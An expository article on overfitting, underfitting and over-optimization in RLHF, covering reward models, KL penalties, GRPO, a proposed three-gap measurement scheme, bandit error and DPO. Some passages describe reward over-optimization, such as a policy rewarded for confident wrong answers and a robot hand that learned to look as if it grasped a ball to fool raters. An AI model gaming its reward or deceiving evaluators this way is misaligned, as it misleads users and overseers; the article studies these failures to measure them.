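# Overfitting and underfitting in reinforcement learning from human feedback

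## How models are trained on scores, and what overfitting means in statistics

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its responses, rather than on text it should copy. People compare responses, a separate model learns to predict which ones they will pick and gives each response a numerical score, and the language model then learns to write responses with higher scores. Any model fitted to limited data can match accidents of that data that will not recur, which statisticians call overfitting, or miss real patterns, which they call underfitting. Both terms have exact definitions in statistics, but people who train language models use them often and not always with the same meaning.

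### From demonstrations to a reward model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. So for a prompt x, such as "Why is the sky blue?", the model defines a probability π(y | x) for each complete response y. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with learning from rewards, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats the whole response as a single action, which is the usual convention. The policy is then the language model, seen as a probability distribution over responses.

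*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes the recipe that later work builds on. OpenAI began with GPT-3, a model trained only to continue text, and hired about 40 contractors to write good responses and rank responses from models. In the first step, supervised fine-tuning, OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate the written responses on about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model is the initial policy, which is the starting point for reinforcement learning and the baseline for measuring any later change.

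The next step is to collect comparisons. Suppose the initial policy writes two responses to the question about the sky. Response A explains that air scatters blue light more strongly than red. Response B is smoother and more confident, but attributes the colour to reflection from the sea. A rater who knows some physics picks A, and that choice is one data point. OpenAI's contractors ranked four to nine responses for each of 33,000 prompts, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes Anthropic's version, in which crowdworkers chose between two responses at each step of a conversation.

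A reward model then learns from these choices. It takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, r(x, y). To connect numbers with choices, developers borrow a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. Give each contestant a positive strength s, and let A beat B with probability s_A / (s_A + s_B). Write each strength as the exponential of a score, s = exp(r), divide top and bottom by s_A, and the Bradley-Terry formula takes the form used in RLHF:

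P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, A) − r(x, B)]))

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being picked. If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, raters should pick A 73% of the time, and a lead of 2 points would raise that to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices more probable. The loss for each pair is minus the logarithm of the formula's probability for the response the rater picked. With scores of 1.5 and 0.5, the loss is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B, so a choice that goes against the current scores moves them much more.

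The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing, and a reward of 1.5 has no meaning on its own. The zero point is arbitrary, and OpenAI set it by shifting the scores so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged 0. Because raters compare responses to the same prompt, their choices also don't show whether a 1.5 on one prompt is better than a 1.0 on another.

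### Raising the score

In the reinforcement learning step the policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. OpenAI used 31,000 prompts here, with no human labels at all. Each response gets one score and the episode ends, an arrangement known in the literature as a bandit problem. The quantity to maximise is

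average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the initial policy and the average runs over prompts and over responses that the policy itself writes.

The second term contains the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the initial policy's. It is the average of the natural logarithm of π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) over responses drawn from π. It is measured in nats and is zero when the two policies agree. Suppose A and B are the only possible responses and the initial policy writes each half the time. A trained policy that writes A 90% of the time raises the average reward from 1.0 to 1.4, with a divergence of 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. The coefficient β sets how heavily the divergence is penalized. At β = 1, the penalty of 0.37 nearly cancels the 0.4-point gain in reward, and the optimal policy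 writes A only 73% of the time. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy writes A more than 99.9% of the time. OpenAI added the penalty to limit over-optimization, which means pursuing a higher score past the point where real quality improves with it.

Best-of-n is a simpler way to get higher scores, and it doesn't change the model. The developer draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. With the evenly split policy above, best-of-2 returns A three times in four, and best-of-4 returns it fifteen times in sixteen.

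The zero of the scale is arbitrary, so the algorithm needs a baseline to determine whether 1.5 is a good score for a particular prompt. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm OpenAI used for InstructGPT, trains an additional network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the expected score. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops this network and compares each response with the policy's other responses to the same prompt. Suppose the policy writes four responses about the sky: A with a score of 1.5, B with 0.5, and two others with 0. Subtracting the group's mean of 0.5 leaves +1.0, 0, −0.5 and −0.5. The update pushes the probability of A up and that of the last two down. B gets no push, even though its score is positive, because that score equals the mean. Every token in a response receives the same number, so a wrong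 sentence in a good response is reinforced as much as the rest.

*DeepSeekMath* draws 64 responses per question and also divides each difference by the group's standard deviation. In the example, the standard deviation is about 0.61, so a difference of +1.0 becomes +1.63. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits this step because, according to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), the division introduces a bias that depends on the question's difficulty.

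A program can supply the score instead of a reward model. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, it can check the final answer and return 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, which is called a verifiable reward. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, train models on mathematics with this kind of reward and the group-relative update. If one of four answers is right, the mean score is 0.25, so the right answer gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25 before any division. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every score equals the mean, so the policy learns nothing from the problem.

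Training recipes have become much more complex since InstructGPT. The last stage of DeepSeek R1's training, for instance, combined verifiable rewards for reasoning problems with reward models for general preferences. Lambert also describes pipelines from 2026 in which developers train separate specialist models, each with its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and then merge their skills into one model. Kimi K3 draws on nine specialists and DeepSeek V4 on more than ten.

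### Overfitting and underfitting in statistics

The statistical definitions concern a simpler situation. There is a fixed dataset of n examples, each an input with its correct label, and all of them come independently from one distribution. A predictor guesses the label from the input, and a loss function grades the guess, for instance by squared error. The average loss on the n examples is the empirical risk, or training error. The average loss over the whole distribution is the population risk. The difference between them is what *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, calls the generalization gap:

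generalization gap = population risk − empirical risk

Practitioners can't compute the population risk of a real problem exactly because they don't have the whole distribution, so they estimate it on a test set, a batch of examples withheld from training. They can't rely on the training error instead, because the predictor was chosen to make that error small.

A toy problem illustrates this. Let x be 0, 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and let a fair coin toss decide whether the label y is x plus 1 or x minus 1. The best predictor is the line y = x, which still has an average squared error of 1 because the coin toss is unpredictable. The training set is (0, 1), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 4). The results below are for three families of curves, with least squares selecting the curve in each family that has the smallest training error. The test errors are exact, as if the test set were infinite.

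| Family | Fitted curve | Training error | Test error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constants | y = 1.5 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0 |
| Straight lines | y = x | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Parabolas | y = (x − 1)² | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The constant underfits: it does badly on the training set and just as badly on new data. The parabola overfits. It runs through all four points, coin tosses included, and its error on new data is twice that of the line. (The sample is a lucky one for the line. Most samples would tilt or shift it. Over the 16 ways the four coin tosses can fall, the line's gap averages 1, against 1.5 for the parabola.)

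Statisticians split the difference between a predictor's error and the best possible error into two parts. Approximation error is how much worse the best member of the chosen family is than the best predictor of any kind. Estimation error comes from the limited sample, and is how much worse the fitted curve is than the best member of its family. The constant's excess of 1.25 is all approximation error, because no other constant would do better and more data would not help. The parabola's excess of 1 is all estimation error, because a parabola with no curvature is a straight line, and least squares would find that line with enough data. So underfitting calls for a richer family, and overfitting calls for more data or less freedom in the fit. Terminology varies, however. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) calls the estimation error "excess risk", which *Patterns,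 predictions, and actions* lists as another name for the gap.

The same pattern appears in larger problems. In EPFL's *polynomial regression*, a teaching page on fitting polynomials to noisy data, the training error falls with every increase in degree. The test error reaches its minimum of 0.109 around degree 8, just above the irreducible error of 0.1, and rises steeply from degree 14.

Sources differ on whether a gap between performance on training data and on new data is enough to count as overfitting. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) applies the word to any large gap. The textbook chapter *Generalization* treats a gap as less of a concern, noting that the best deep learning models often do far better on training data than on new data, and that the error on new data is what matters in the end. This view seems more useful for language models, because further training can widen the gap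 while performance on new data is still improving.

### A learned scorer and self-written data

Reward models can overfit in the classical sense, because they are trained on a fixed set of labelled comparisons with a single loss. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that one pass through the shuffled comparisons was enough to cause overfitting, because each response appeared in several pairs. Processing all the pairs from one prompt together solved the problem. The supervised fine-tuned models also overfitted after one pass through their data, as measured by the loss on withheld demonstrations. OpenAI still trained them for 16 passes, because the extra training improved both their reward model scores and their human ratings.

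Reinforcement learning departs further from the classical theory because the policy generates its own responses instead of learning from a fixed dataset. As the policy changes, so does the distribution of text that the reward model scores. Most of OpenAI's comparisons involved responses from models that had been fine-tuned but not yet trained with reinforcement learning. The classical theory assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution, and this assumption holds less well for the reward model as the policy moves away from those earlier models.

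Squared error was the right loss for the toy problem by definition, but a reward model's score is an estimate from a finite sample of raters' choices, with its own generalization gap. Suppose most of the raters had known less physics, and the reward model had learned to reward confidence instead of correctness. Response B would then outscore A, and the policy would learn to write like B. It might do so as readily on new prompts as on the training prompts, in which case comparing the scores on the two sets would show no gap.

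Researchers have extended the term "overfitting" to such cases, but they test for it in three different ways, and a policy can fail any one of the tests while passing the other two. Bai and colleagues use the term when a policy's score under the reward model that trained it diverges from its score under a second reward model, fitted to the other half of the comparisons. OpenAI used a separate group of raters to test whether InstructGPT had overfitted to the preferences of the contractors who supplied its training data. Tan and colleagues, whose reward is a fixed automatic check, stay closest to the textbook meaning. They report overfitting when training repeats the same problems 100 times and results on withheld problems get worse.

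## Defining overfitting and underfitting for a scored policy

Each of these three tests compares a policy's apparent improvement under training conditions with its improvement after one condition changes. A developer can change the prompts, use a different reward model, or have people judge the responses instead. If the developer makes these changes one after another, in that order, the drops in measured improvement add up to the total difference between the improvement seen in training and the improvement people see.

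### Four measurements and three gaps

Improvement here always means improvement over the initial policy. The four measurements are:

- I₁, on the training prompts, under the reward model that trained the policy
- I₂, on new prompts, under the same reward model
- I₃, on those new prompts, under a second reward model, fitted to comparisons that neither the policy nor the first reward model has used
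- I₄, on those new prompts, as people judge the responses

The total shortfall is I₁ − I₄, and it splits exactly:

I₁ − I₄ = (I₁ − I₂) + (I₂ − I₃) + (I₃ − I₄)

The identity holds for any four numbers, since I₂ and I₃ cancel. We call I₁ − I₂ the prompt gap, I₂ − I₃ the reward-sample gap, and I₃ − I₄ the shared-error gap. The last is named for errors that both reward models share, which can't show up as a difference between them. These labels are new, and other authors divide the gaps differently.

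Suppose a developer measures improvement by win rate. The trained policy and the initial policy each write one response to every prompt, and the win rate is how often the trained policy's response is judged better. A policy that has learned nothing wins 50% of the time.

| Prompts | Judge | Win rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Training reward model | 84% | |
| New | Training reward model | 80% | 4 points (prompt gap) |
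| New | Second reward model | 71% | 9 points (reward-sample gap) |
| New | People | 62% | 9 points (shared-error gap) |

In training, the policy seemed to be 34 points better than even, but people see an advantage of only 12 points, a gap of 22. A developer who checked only new prompts would have found 4 points of that gap.

A policy is overfit in a given respect to the extent that the corresponding gap is positive. Overfitting is therefore a matter of degree, and calling a policy overfit is incomplete without naming the gap. Overfitting isn't harmful in itself. The policy in the table is still better than the one it started from, and more training might improve it further. Over-optimization concerns how quality changes during a run, so a single checkpoint can't establish it. If an earlier checkpoint had a win rate of 74% on new prompts under the training reward model and 66% with people,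 the later rise to 80% came with a loss of real quality. If people had instead given that checkpoint 57%, quality was still rising while the gaps widened.

Gaps can be negative, for instance when people like the new responses better than the second reward model predicts, so a small total can hide large gaps of opposite sign. Measurement errors also move points between neighbouring gaps. If the second reward model scores this policy 3 points too low, the reward-sample gap grows by 3, the shared-error gap shrinks by 3, and the total stays at 22.

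A verifiable reward has no reward-sample gap, because a program that checks answers has no sample of comparisons to overfit. A shared-error gap can remain if people want more than a correct final answer. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) divides the generalization gap in this setting into an extrinsic error, which comes from having a limited set of prompts, and an intrinsic error, which comes from estimating the average reward from a few responses per prompt. The intrinsic error is noise in the measurement of I₁ and I₂, and it would disappear if the developer could average over every response the policy might write.

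### Why improvement, and why a common unit

Raw rewards are unsuitable for these comparisons because their zero point is arbitrary. Bai and colleagues subtracted each reward model's mean score on a held-out dataset before comparing two models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) shifted each reward model so that the initial policy's mean score was 0. Subtracting the initial policy's score on the same prompts also cancels any constant that the reward model adds to every response to a particular prompt.

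Subtracting the initial policy's score also helps with the prompt gap. Suppose a policy averages 1.5 on the training prompts and 1.2 on new ones, an apparent prompt gap of 0.3. If the initial policy averaged 0.6 and 0.3 on the same two sets, the trained policy gained 0.9 on both, and the training prompts were already scoring higher before training.

Scale is a separate problem, because one reward model may spread its scores twice as widely as another, and people make choices rather than assign reward points. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) standardises rewards before comparing them, so that reward functions that would rank policies identically count as equal. An advantage of win rates is that people can supply them directly.

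Rewards should be converted to a win rate by averaging the Bradley-Terry win probabilities across prompts, rather than by counting a win whenever the trained policy's response has the higher score. If the trained policy's response leads by 0.5 on every prompt, counting gives a win rate of 100%, but the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that people will pick that response only 62% of the time. Counting would therefore make a perfectly accurate reward model appear to overestimate the win rate by 38 points. Averaging avoids this error, provided that the reward model's probabilities match the frequency of people's choices.

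Bai and colleagues express their measurements in Elo points, the chess rating scale, on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. The win rates in the table become leads of 288, 241, 156 and 85 points, with gaps of 47, 85 and 71. The reward-sample gap is larger than the shared-error gap in Elo, although both are 9 percentage points in win rate, because each percentage point corresponds to more Elo points the further the win rate is from 50%. Neither unit is the correct one, so a claim that one gap exceeds another is safe only if the difference is large enough to hold in both.

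The same paper shows why people and the second reward model should judge the same prompts. Its reward model greatly overestimated how much crowdworkers would prefer the later checkpoints of a run. When Bai and colleagues scored the crowdworkers' actual conversations instead of the held-out prompts, a significant part of the discrepancy disappeared. The scheme above would have counted that part in the shared-error gap, even though it came from a change of prompts. They also warn against chaining comparisons, because if A leads B by 2 reward points and B leads C by 2, A's true lead over C may well be less than 4. Comparing every checkpoint directly with the initial policy avoids that problem.

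### The dispute over the word "overfitting"

Lambert's chapter *Over Optimization* in the RLHF textbook distinguishes overfitting from over-optimization. An overfit model has memorised its training examples, so it does worse on held-out data under the same measure. An over-optimized policy has become better at earning the proxy reward, but the proxy no longer matches what users want. Lambert's lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* adds that the higher scores also hold on validation data, and concludes that over-optimization is "a measurement/metric problem" rather than a generalization problem.

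Other researchers, including Bai and colleagues, use "overfitting" for what Lambert excludes. Wolf and colleagues say that in over-optimization "models overfit to the reward function", and they measure this on unseen instructions by comparing the proxy reward with the score from a much larger gold reward model that stands in for human raters. Gao and colleagues reverse the relation by treating overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In overfitting, the measure is the score on a finite set of examples.

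These usages give very different amounts of overfitting in the worked example. Lambert's overfitting is the prompt gap of 4 points, and Bai and colleagues' is the reward-sample gap of 9 points. Wolf and colleagues' comparison would cover the whole gap between the training reward model and people, which is 18 points.

Lambert is right that new prompts can't reveal those 18 points. But a faulty measure can be faulty because it failed to generalize. Imagine that a developer trains many reward models by the same recipe, each on a fresh sample of comparisons, and let r̄ be their average. The reward model that trained the policy is r₁ = r̄ + e₁, where e₁ is the part of its score that depends on the accidents of its own sample. The second reward model is r₂ = r̄ + e₂. Training has pushed the policy towards responses with a high r₁, and therefore towards responses with a high e₁. It had no access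 to e₂, which averages to zero over all the samples the developer might have drawn. So, in reward units and on average, the reward-sample gap measures how much of the policy's improvement came from e₁. The shared-error gap measures the difference between r̄ and people's judgment. Statisticians would call these the effects of variance and bias. (With win rates the correspondence is only approximate, because the Bradley-Terry formula is curved.)

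*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example in which the error comes entirely from variance. Three possible responses have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Raters compare the first with the second 1,000 times, but the first with the third only once. Their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, so there is a 27% chance that the single comparison favours the third response. If it does, the reward model can always reduce its loss by raising the third response's score, and training to convergence makes its lead over the first grow without limit. A policy that maximises this reward writes the third response every time and earns a true reward of 0. A second reward model, fitted to an independent sample of the same kind, would have a 73% chance of ranking the two responses correctly, and with unlimited comparisons the error would vanish.

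This is ordinary overfitting in the reward model, which the policy inherits indirectly. Lambert's list of the causes of over-optimization, which follows a 2023 talk by John Schulman, includes estimation error from overfitting the reward model. Zhu and colleagues overstate the case when they call such thinly covered comparisons the root cause of over-optimization, though they concede that bias may also contribute.

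Bias alone can produce the effect. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) proves this in a setting outside RLHF. The winner's curse is the tendency of the option with the best estimate to turn out worse than its estimate. In the paper's example, an analyst fits a straight line to the outcomes of randomly assigned treatments with strengths between 0 and 1. The line is accurate on average, but it recommends strength 1, where the real outcome is zero. Splitting the sample doesn't help, because a line fitted to the other half has the same wrong shape. Gao and colleagues describe a similar failure in reward models. If longer answers are always better in the comparison data, a reward model may learn that length is always good and keep rewarding extra length where it no longer helps. A second reward model trained on comparisons from the same source would probably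 learn the same rule.

Such errors can do great damage even when they are rare in the comparison data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) makes the point that average error is the wrong thing to look at, because optimization selects particular responses and what matters is the error on those. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, put a limit on the damage. For a reward on a scale from 0 to 1, the average error on the policy's responses is at most

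C × (root-mean-square error on the reward model's training distribution)

where C grows as the policy moves away from that distribution. If the prompts are the same and the initial policy wrote the responses that raters compared, C² is at most the largest value, over prompts, of the initial policy's average of (π / π₀)². The policy from the previous section, which went from writing response A half the time to writing it 90% of the time, has a C of 1.28. For best-of-1000 without ties, C is about 22. A reward model with a typical error of only 0.02 could then overrate the chosen responses by as much as 0.45. This is a worst case, and real errors need not line up so badly.

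Tang and colleagues' analysis is also the closest published equivalent of the three gaps. They bound the difference between the measured and the true objective by a sampling error, a reward shift error and an error from clipping the KL penalty. Their sampling error covers the choice of prompts and responses, and their reward shift error combines the reward-sample and shared-error gaps. The clipping error has no counterpart in the table because improvement, as defined above, excludes the KL penalty.

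More data can correct some of the errors that count as bias because two reward models share them. For example, both models may be wrong about very good responses because neither has seen any, and both would extrapolate in much the same way. Comparisons of better responses could correct this shared error, but more of the original data might not. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) argue that the reward model's parameters become an inconsistent estimate as the policy changes, meaning that more data from the old distribution would not bring them to the right values. The two reward models may also start from the same pretrained language model and inherit its errors. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that correlated failures of this kind limit their test.

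It is also unsettled which errors make quality fall and which only make it rise more slowly than the score. Gao and colleagues consider a proxy reward equal to the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. If the noise has a quarter of the true reward's variance, each extra point of proxy reward raises the expected true reward by 0.8 points, however high the score goes. Such noise opens a gap between the two rewards but never causes a decline in true reward. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) calls this the most fundamental and unavoidable form of the problem. Because true reward did decline in their experiments, Gao and colleagues mainly blame failures outside the reward model's training distribution. Zhu and colleagues' example shows that sampling error can also cause a decline when a few responses have very little data.

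"Overfitting to the reward model" accurately describes the reward-sample gap, but it is misleading for the shared-error gap, because a fresh sample of similar comparisons would leave that gap in place. "Over-optimization" can apply whichever gap is responsible. Neither term covers cases where the raters themselves are wrong. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. Raters fooled this way would report a high I₄, and all three gaps could still be zero.

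### Underfitting

A policy underfits the reward signal it was trained on if more or better optimization against that signal, on the same prompts, would still raise the policy's quality as people judge it.

Suppose that training against a particular reward model can raise a policy's human win rate to 66% before it starts to fall. A policy that stops at 62% on the way up is underfit by 4 points. A policy that has passed the peak and fallen back to 62% is over-optimized, even though people rate the two equally. If training against a worse reward model can raise the win rate only to 55%, a policy that reaches 55% is weak but not underfit, because further training against that reward model won't improve it.

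This differs from failing to maximise the training objective. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) divides a policy's shortfall into concentration, generalization and optimization errors. The optimization error is the distance between the trained policy and a stationary point of the training objective, where small adjustments would bring no further gain. An underfit policy usually has a large optimization error, but a policy past its peak quality may have one too, because the proxy reward can keep rising long after quality has begun to fall. Reducing the optimization error would then make the policy worse.

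A policy can also be underfit when the gap is large. The policy in the table scores 22 points lower under human judgment than in training, but it is still underfit if another thousand training steps would raise it from 62% to 64%.

A single run can be underfit on some prompts and over-optimized on others. Suppose half the new prompts ask for help with code and half ask for medical advice. Between two checkpoints, the human win rate rises from 58% to 66% on code and falls from 64% to 58% on medical advice, so the overall win rate rises slightly, from 61% to 62%. The policy has more to learn about code but is already over-optimized on medical advice, perhaps because the reward model favours confident answers. Bai and colleagues saw this kind of split between helpfulness and harmlessness in an early run. The gaps are also averages over prompts, so a reward-sample gap of 9 points could be 18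 on one half of the prompts and zero on the other.

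## What changes when each response gets only one score

In the toy problem from the first section, every training point came with its correct label, so a learner could calculate any curve's error at any point. But in reinforcement learning, a policy writes one response to a prompt and gets one score, without learning how its other possible responses would have scored. Researchers call this a contextual bandit, by analogy with a gambler who pulls one arm of a slot machine at a time and never finds out what the other arms would have paid. The prompt is the context, and each possible response is an arm.

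A reward model could in principle score every possible response to a prompt, which would turn the problem back into something like supervised learning. But even with only two options for each token, there are about 10³⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, so the policy gets scores for only a tiny fraction of them.

### Bandit error

Much of the theory concerns logged data, such as a website's record of which article it recommended to each visitor and whether the visitor read it. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, describe such a log as biased and incomplete, because it over-represents the options the old system favored and has no feedback on the options that system didn't choose for each visitor.

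Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Contextual Bandits with Overparameterized Models*, measure what this missing feedback costs. Let V(π) be the average true reward of a policy π, and let π* be the best possible policy. A policy's regret is V(π*) minus its own V. Now train two policies from the same family on the same prompts. One of them, π_F, gets full feedback, meaning the reward of every response. The other, π_B, gets only the reward of the response in the log. The regret of π_B, averaged over possible datasets, has three parts:

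regret = [V(π*) − best V in the family] + [best V in the family − V(π_F)] + [V(π_F) − V(π_B)]

These are the approximation error, the estimation error and a new term, the bandit error. The bandit error can be negative. If the old system chose well and the rewards are very noisy, a policy that imitates the old system may do better than one trained on the rewards.

Whether the bandit error is large depends on a property of the training objective that Brandfonbrener and colleagues call action-stability. Write ℓ(a, v) for the loss at a prompt when the log contains response a and the model gives that response the value v. The objective is action-stable at that prompt if there is a single set of values v*, one for each response, such that

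ℓ(a, v*(a)) = the smallest possible ℓ(a, v), for every response a

The same prediction has to be optimal whichever response was logged. A model that predicts rewards under squared error meets this requirement because the true rewards are the best predictions in every case. A policy has trouble meeting it because its values are probabilities that must add up to 1.

In this example, a prompt has two possible responses, with rewards 1 and 2, and each appears in the log half the time. The standard way to estimate a new policy's value from a log is to average r · π(a | x) / p, where r is the reward and p is the probability that the old system chose the response. Dividing by p corrects for how often the old system chose each response. The table shows what a policy should do to maximise its estimated value on this prompt, with and without subtracting a baseline of 1.5 from the reward.

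| Response in the log | Objective, no baseline | Optimal policy | Objective, baseline 1.5 | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse (reward 1) | 2 · π(worse) | always the worse | −1 · π(worse) | always the better |
| Better (reward 2) | 4 · π(better) | always the better | +1 · π(better) | always the better |

Without the baseline, both rewards are positive, so raising the probability of the logged response always improves the objective. A policy flexible enough to treat every prompt separately will copy the log, and its average reward on these prompts will be 1.5, no better than the old system's. With full feedback it would have averaged 2, so the whole regret of 0.5 is bandit error. With the baseline, the sign of the adjusted reward shows which response is better, so the policy picks that one regardless of which was logged.

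The copying policy's estimated reward is the average of 2 and 4, which is 3, more than any policy could earn. The ratio π/p should average 1 for a policy chosen without looking at the log, but copying has raised the average to 2. Swaminathan and Joachims named this propensity overfitting in another paper from 2015. It is easy to confuse with the winner's curse, which Faury, Tanielian and colleagues discuss for the same kind of data as the "optimizer's curse" in *Distributionally Robust Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2019). The winner's curse is usually worst when the estimates are noisy, but here the rewards have no noise and every weight 1/p is the same.

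In supervised learning, adding a constant to the loss doesn't change which predictor is best. Swaminathan and Joachims point out that with logged bandit data, it can change which policy is learned. If we subtract 3 from both rewards in the example, they become −2 and −1, and the policy now avoids whichever response is in the log, so it writes the worse response exactly when the log contains the better one.

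The three gaps from the previous section would not reveal this failure, because they are all measured on newly written responses, and the copying policy's new responses are mediocre even on the training prompts. The policy would look as if it had learned nothing, although it had maximised its objective. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a setting in which a policy that treats each new prompt like the most similar training prompt can provably keep half of the largest possible regret, however much data it gets. With full feedback, the same rule becomes optimal in that setting.

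They also tested large neural networks, for which they have no such proof. In one experiment, a network sorted small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten categories, receiving a reward of 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one. With a baseline of −0.1, the adjusted rewards were 1.1 and 0.1, both positive, and the bandit error was large. With a baseline of +0.1, they were 0.9 and −0.1, and the bandit error was much smaller. Researchers had often tested bandit methods on classification tasks like this one, and those tests hid the problem because, with any baseline between 0 and 1, only the correct answer gets a positive adjusted reward.

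### Why a baseline is rarely enough

The repair works only if exactly one response to each prompt scores above the baseline. If the example had a third response with a reward of 3, a baseline of 1.5 would no longer work, because a policy would learn to copy the response with a reward of 2 if that was the one in its log. A baseline of 2.5 would be stable again, but the developer would have to know how the rewards of the best and second-best responses compare on every prompt. Brandfonbrener and colleagues say that this is generally as hard as learning the value of every response.

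This is even harder with language. Even if the developer found the right baseline, nearly every logged response would score below it, and the model would learn only to avoid that response. If only two responses were possible, that would be enough to identify the other one, but with 10³⁰ it gives almost no guidance on what to write.

Verifiable rewards are a partial exception. A mathematics problem has many correct solutions, all with a reward of 1, so the objective isn't action-stable even with a baseline of 0.5. But a policy that copies whichever correct solution was logged still gets the full reward.

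The alternative is to predict the rewards first and then choose a policy, which is roughly what RLHF does with its reward model. Swaminathan and Joachims dismissed such two-stage methods as known to generalise poorly. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found the reverse with large networks, and they prove that the regret of a policy that always picks the response with the highest prediction is at most

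(2 / √τ) × (root-mean-square error of the predicted rewards)

where τ is the smallest probability that the old system gave to any response. With two equally likely responses, the multiplier is 2.8. With 10³⁰ equally likely responses it is 2 × 10¹⁵, so the guarantee is worthless for language. This is the same difficulty as with the constant C in the previous section.

### Writing fresh responses

In RLHF the policy keeps writing new responses as it trains, which changes the problem. Suppose that it currently writes the better of the two responses with probability q. A basic policy gradient update multiplies the score of the response it wrote by the gradient of that response's log-probability. If the only adjustable parameter is the log-odds of the better response, this gradient is 1 − q when the policy writes the better response and −q when it writes the worse one. The average push on the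 log-odds is

q · 2 · (1 − q) + (1 − q) · 1 · (−q) = q(1 − q)

The average push is q(1 − q), which is positive until the policy always writes the better response. A single update can still go the wrong way, since an update on the worse response makes that response more likely. But the policy will write both responses many times, and the better one gets twice the weight. Subtracting a baseline from both scores doesn't change the average push, because the extra terms cancel. The baseline therefore only affects how noisy the learning is when responses are fresh, rather than determining what the policy learns, as it did with a log.

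That holds on average, but real runs are finite. *DeepSeekMath*'s method subtracts the group's mean score, so a constant shift does not affect even a single update, but it does affect updates in simpler methods. *Rethinking Reinforcement fine-tuning of LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment that changed the rewards for wrong and right answers from 0 and 1 to −1 and 0. The average reward of the Llama and Qwen models then stayed near −1 throughout training, and performance on new problems fell steadily in almost all the curves. A likely reason is that a right answer with a score of 0 causes no update, while a wrong answer loses probability that may well go to other wrong answers.

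Negative scores are even more dangerous when the responses come from an older policy. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) explains that lowering a response's log-probability can improve the objective without limit, because the logarithm goes to minus infinity as the probability goes to zero. When the current policy generates the responses, it soon stops producing the bad one, so training stops lowering its probability. With a fixed dataset, training continues to lower it because the bad response is still in the data. Early stopping, a baseline and a KL penalty all help, but only by partly or wholly ignoring the negative examples.

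Responses can be more or less fresh, because developers often make several updates with each batch. According to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, a blog post from July 2026, language models are unusually sensitive to how fresh the responses are. Even tiny numerical differences between the software that generates the responses and the software that trains the model on them can make a run collapse.

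Fresh responses reduce the bandit error but don't correct errors in the score itself. They may expose more of those errors as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data.

### Training directly on preference pairs

Direct preference optimization (DPO) goes back to a fixed dataset. It relies on the fact that the policy with the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence has a simple form:

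π(y | x) is proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β ln[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)], plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses differences between rewards, so the constant drops out, and the loss for a pair in which the rater picked w over l becomes

−ln σ(β ln[π(w) / π₀(w)] − β ln[π(l) / π₀(l)])

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). The developer can minimise this directly, with no separate reward model and no new responses. The policy acts as its own reward model, and researchers call β ln(π / π₀) its implicit reward.

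Each example compares two responses, so adding a constant to the rewards can't cause the problem described above, but a different kind of overfitting occurs instead. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) consider a pair in which raters always choose the same response. The Bradley-Terry formula gives that choice a probability of 1 only if the difference in reward is infinite, so the optimal policy never writes the other response, whatever the value of β.

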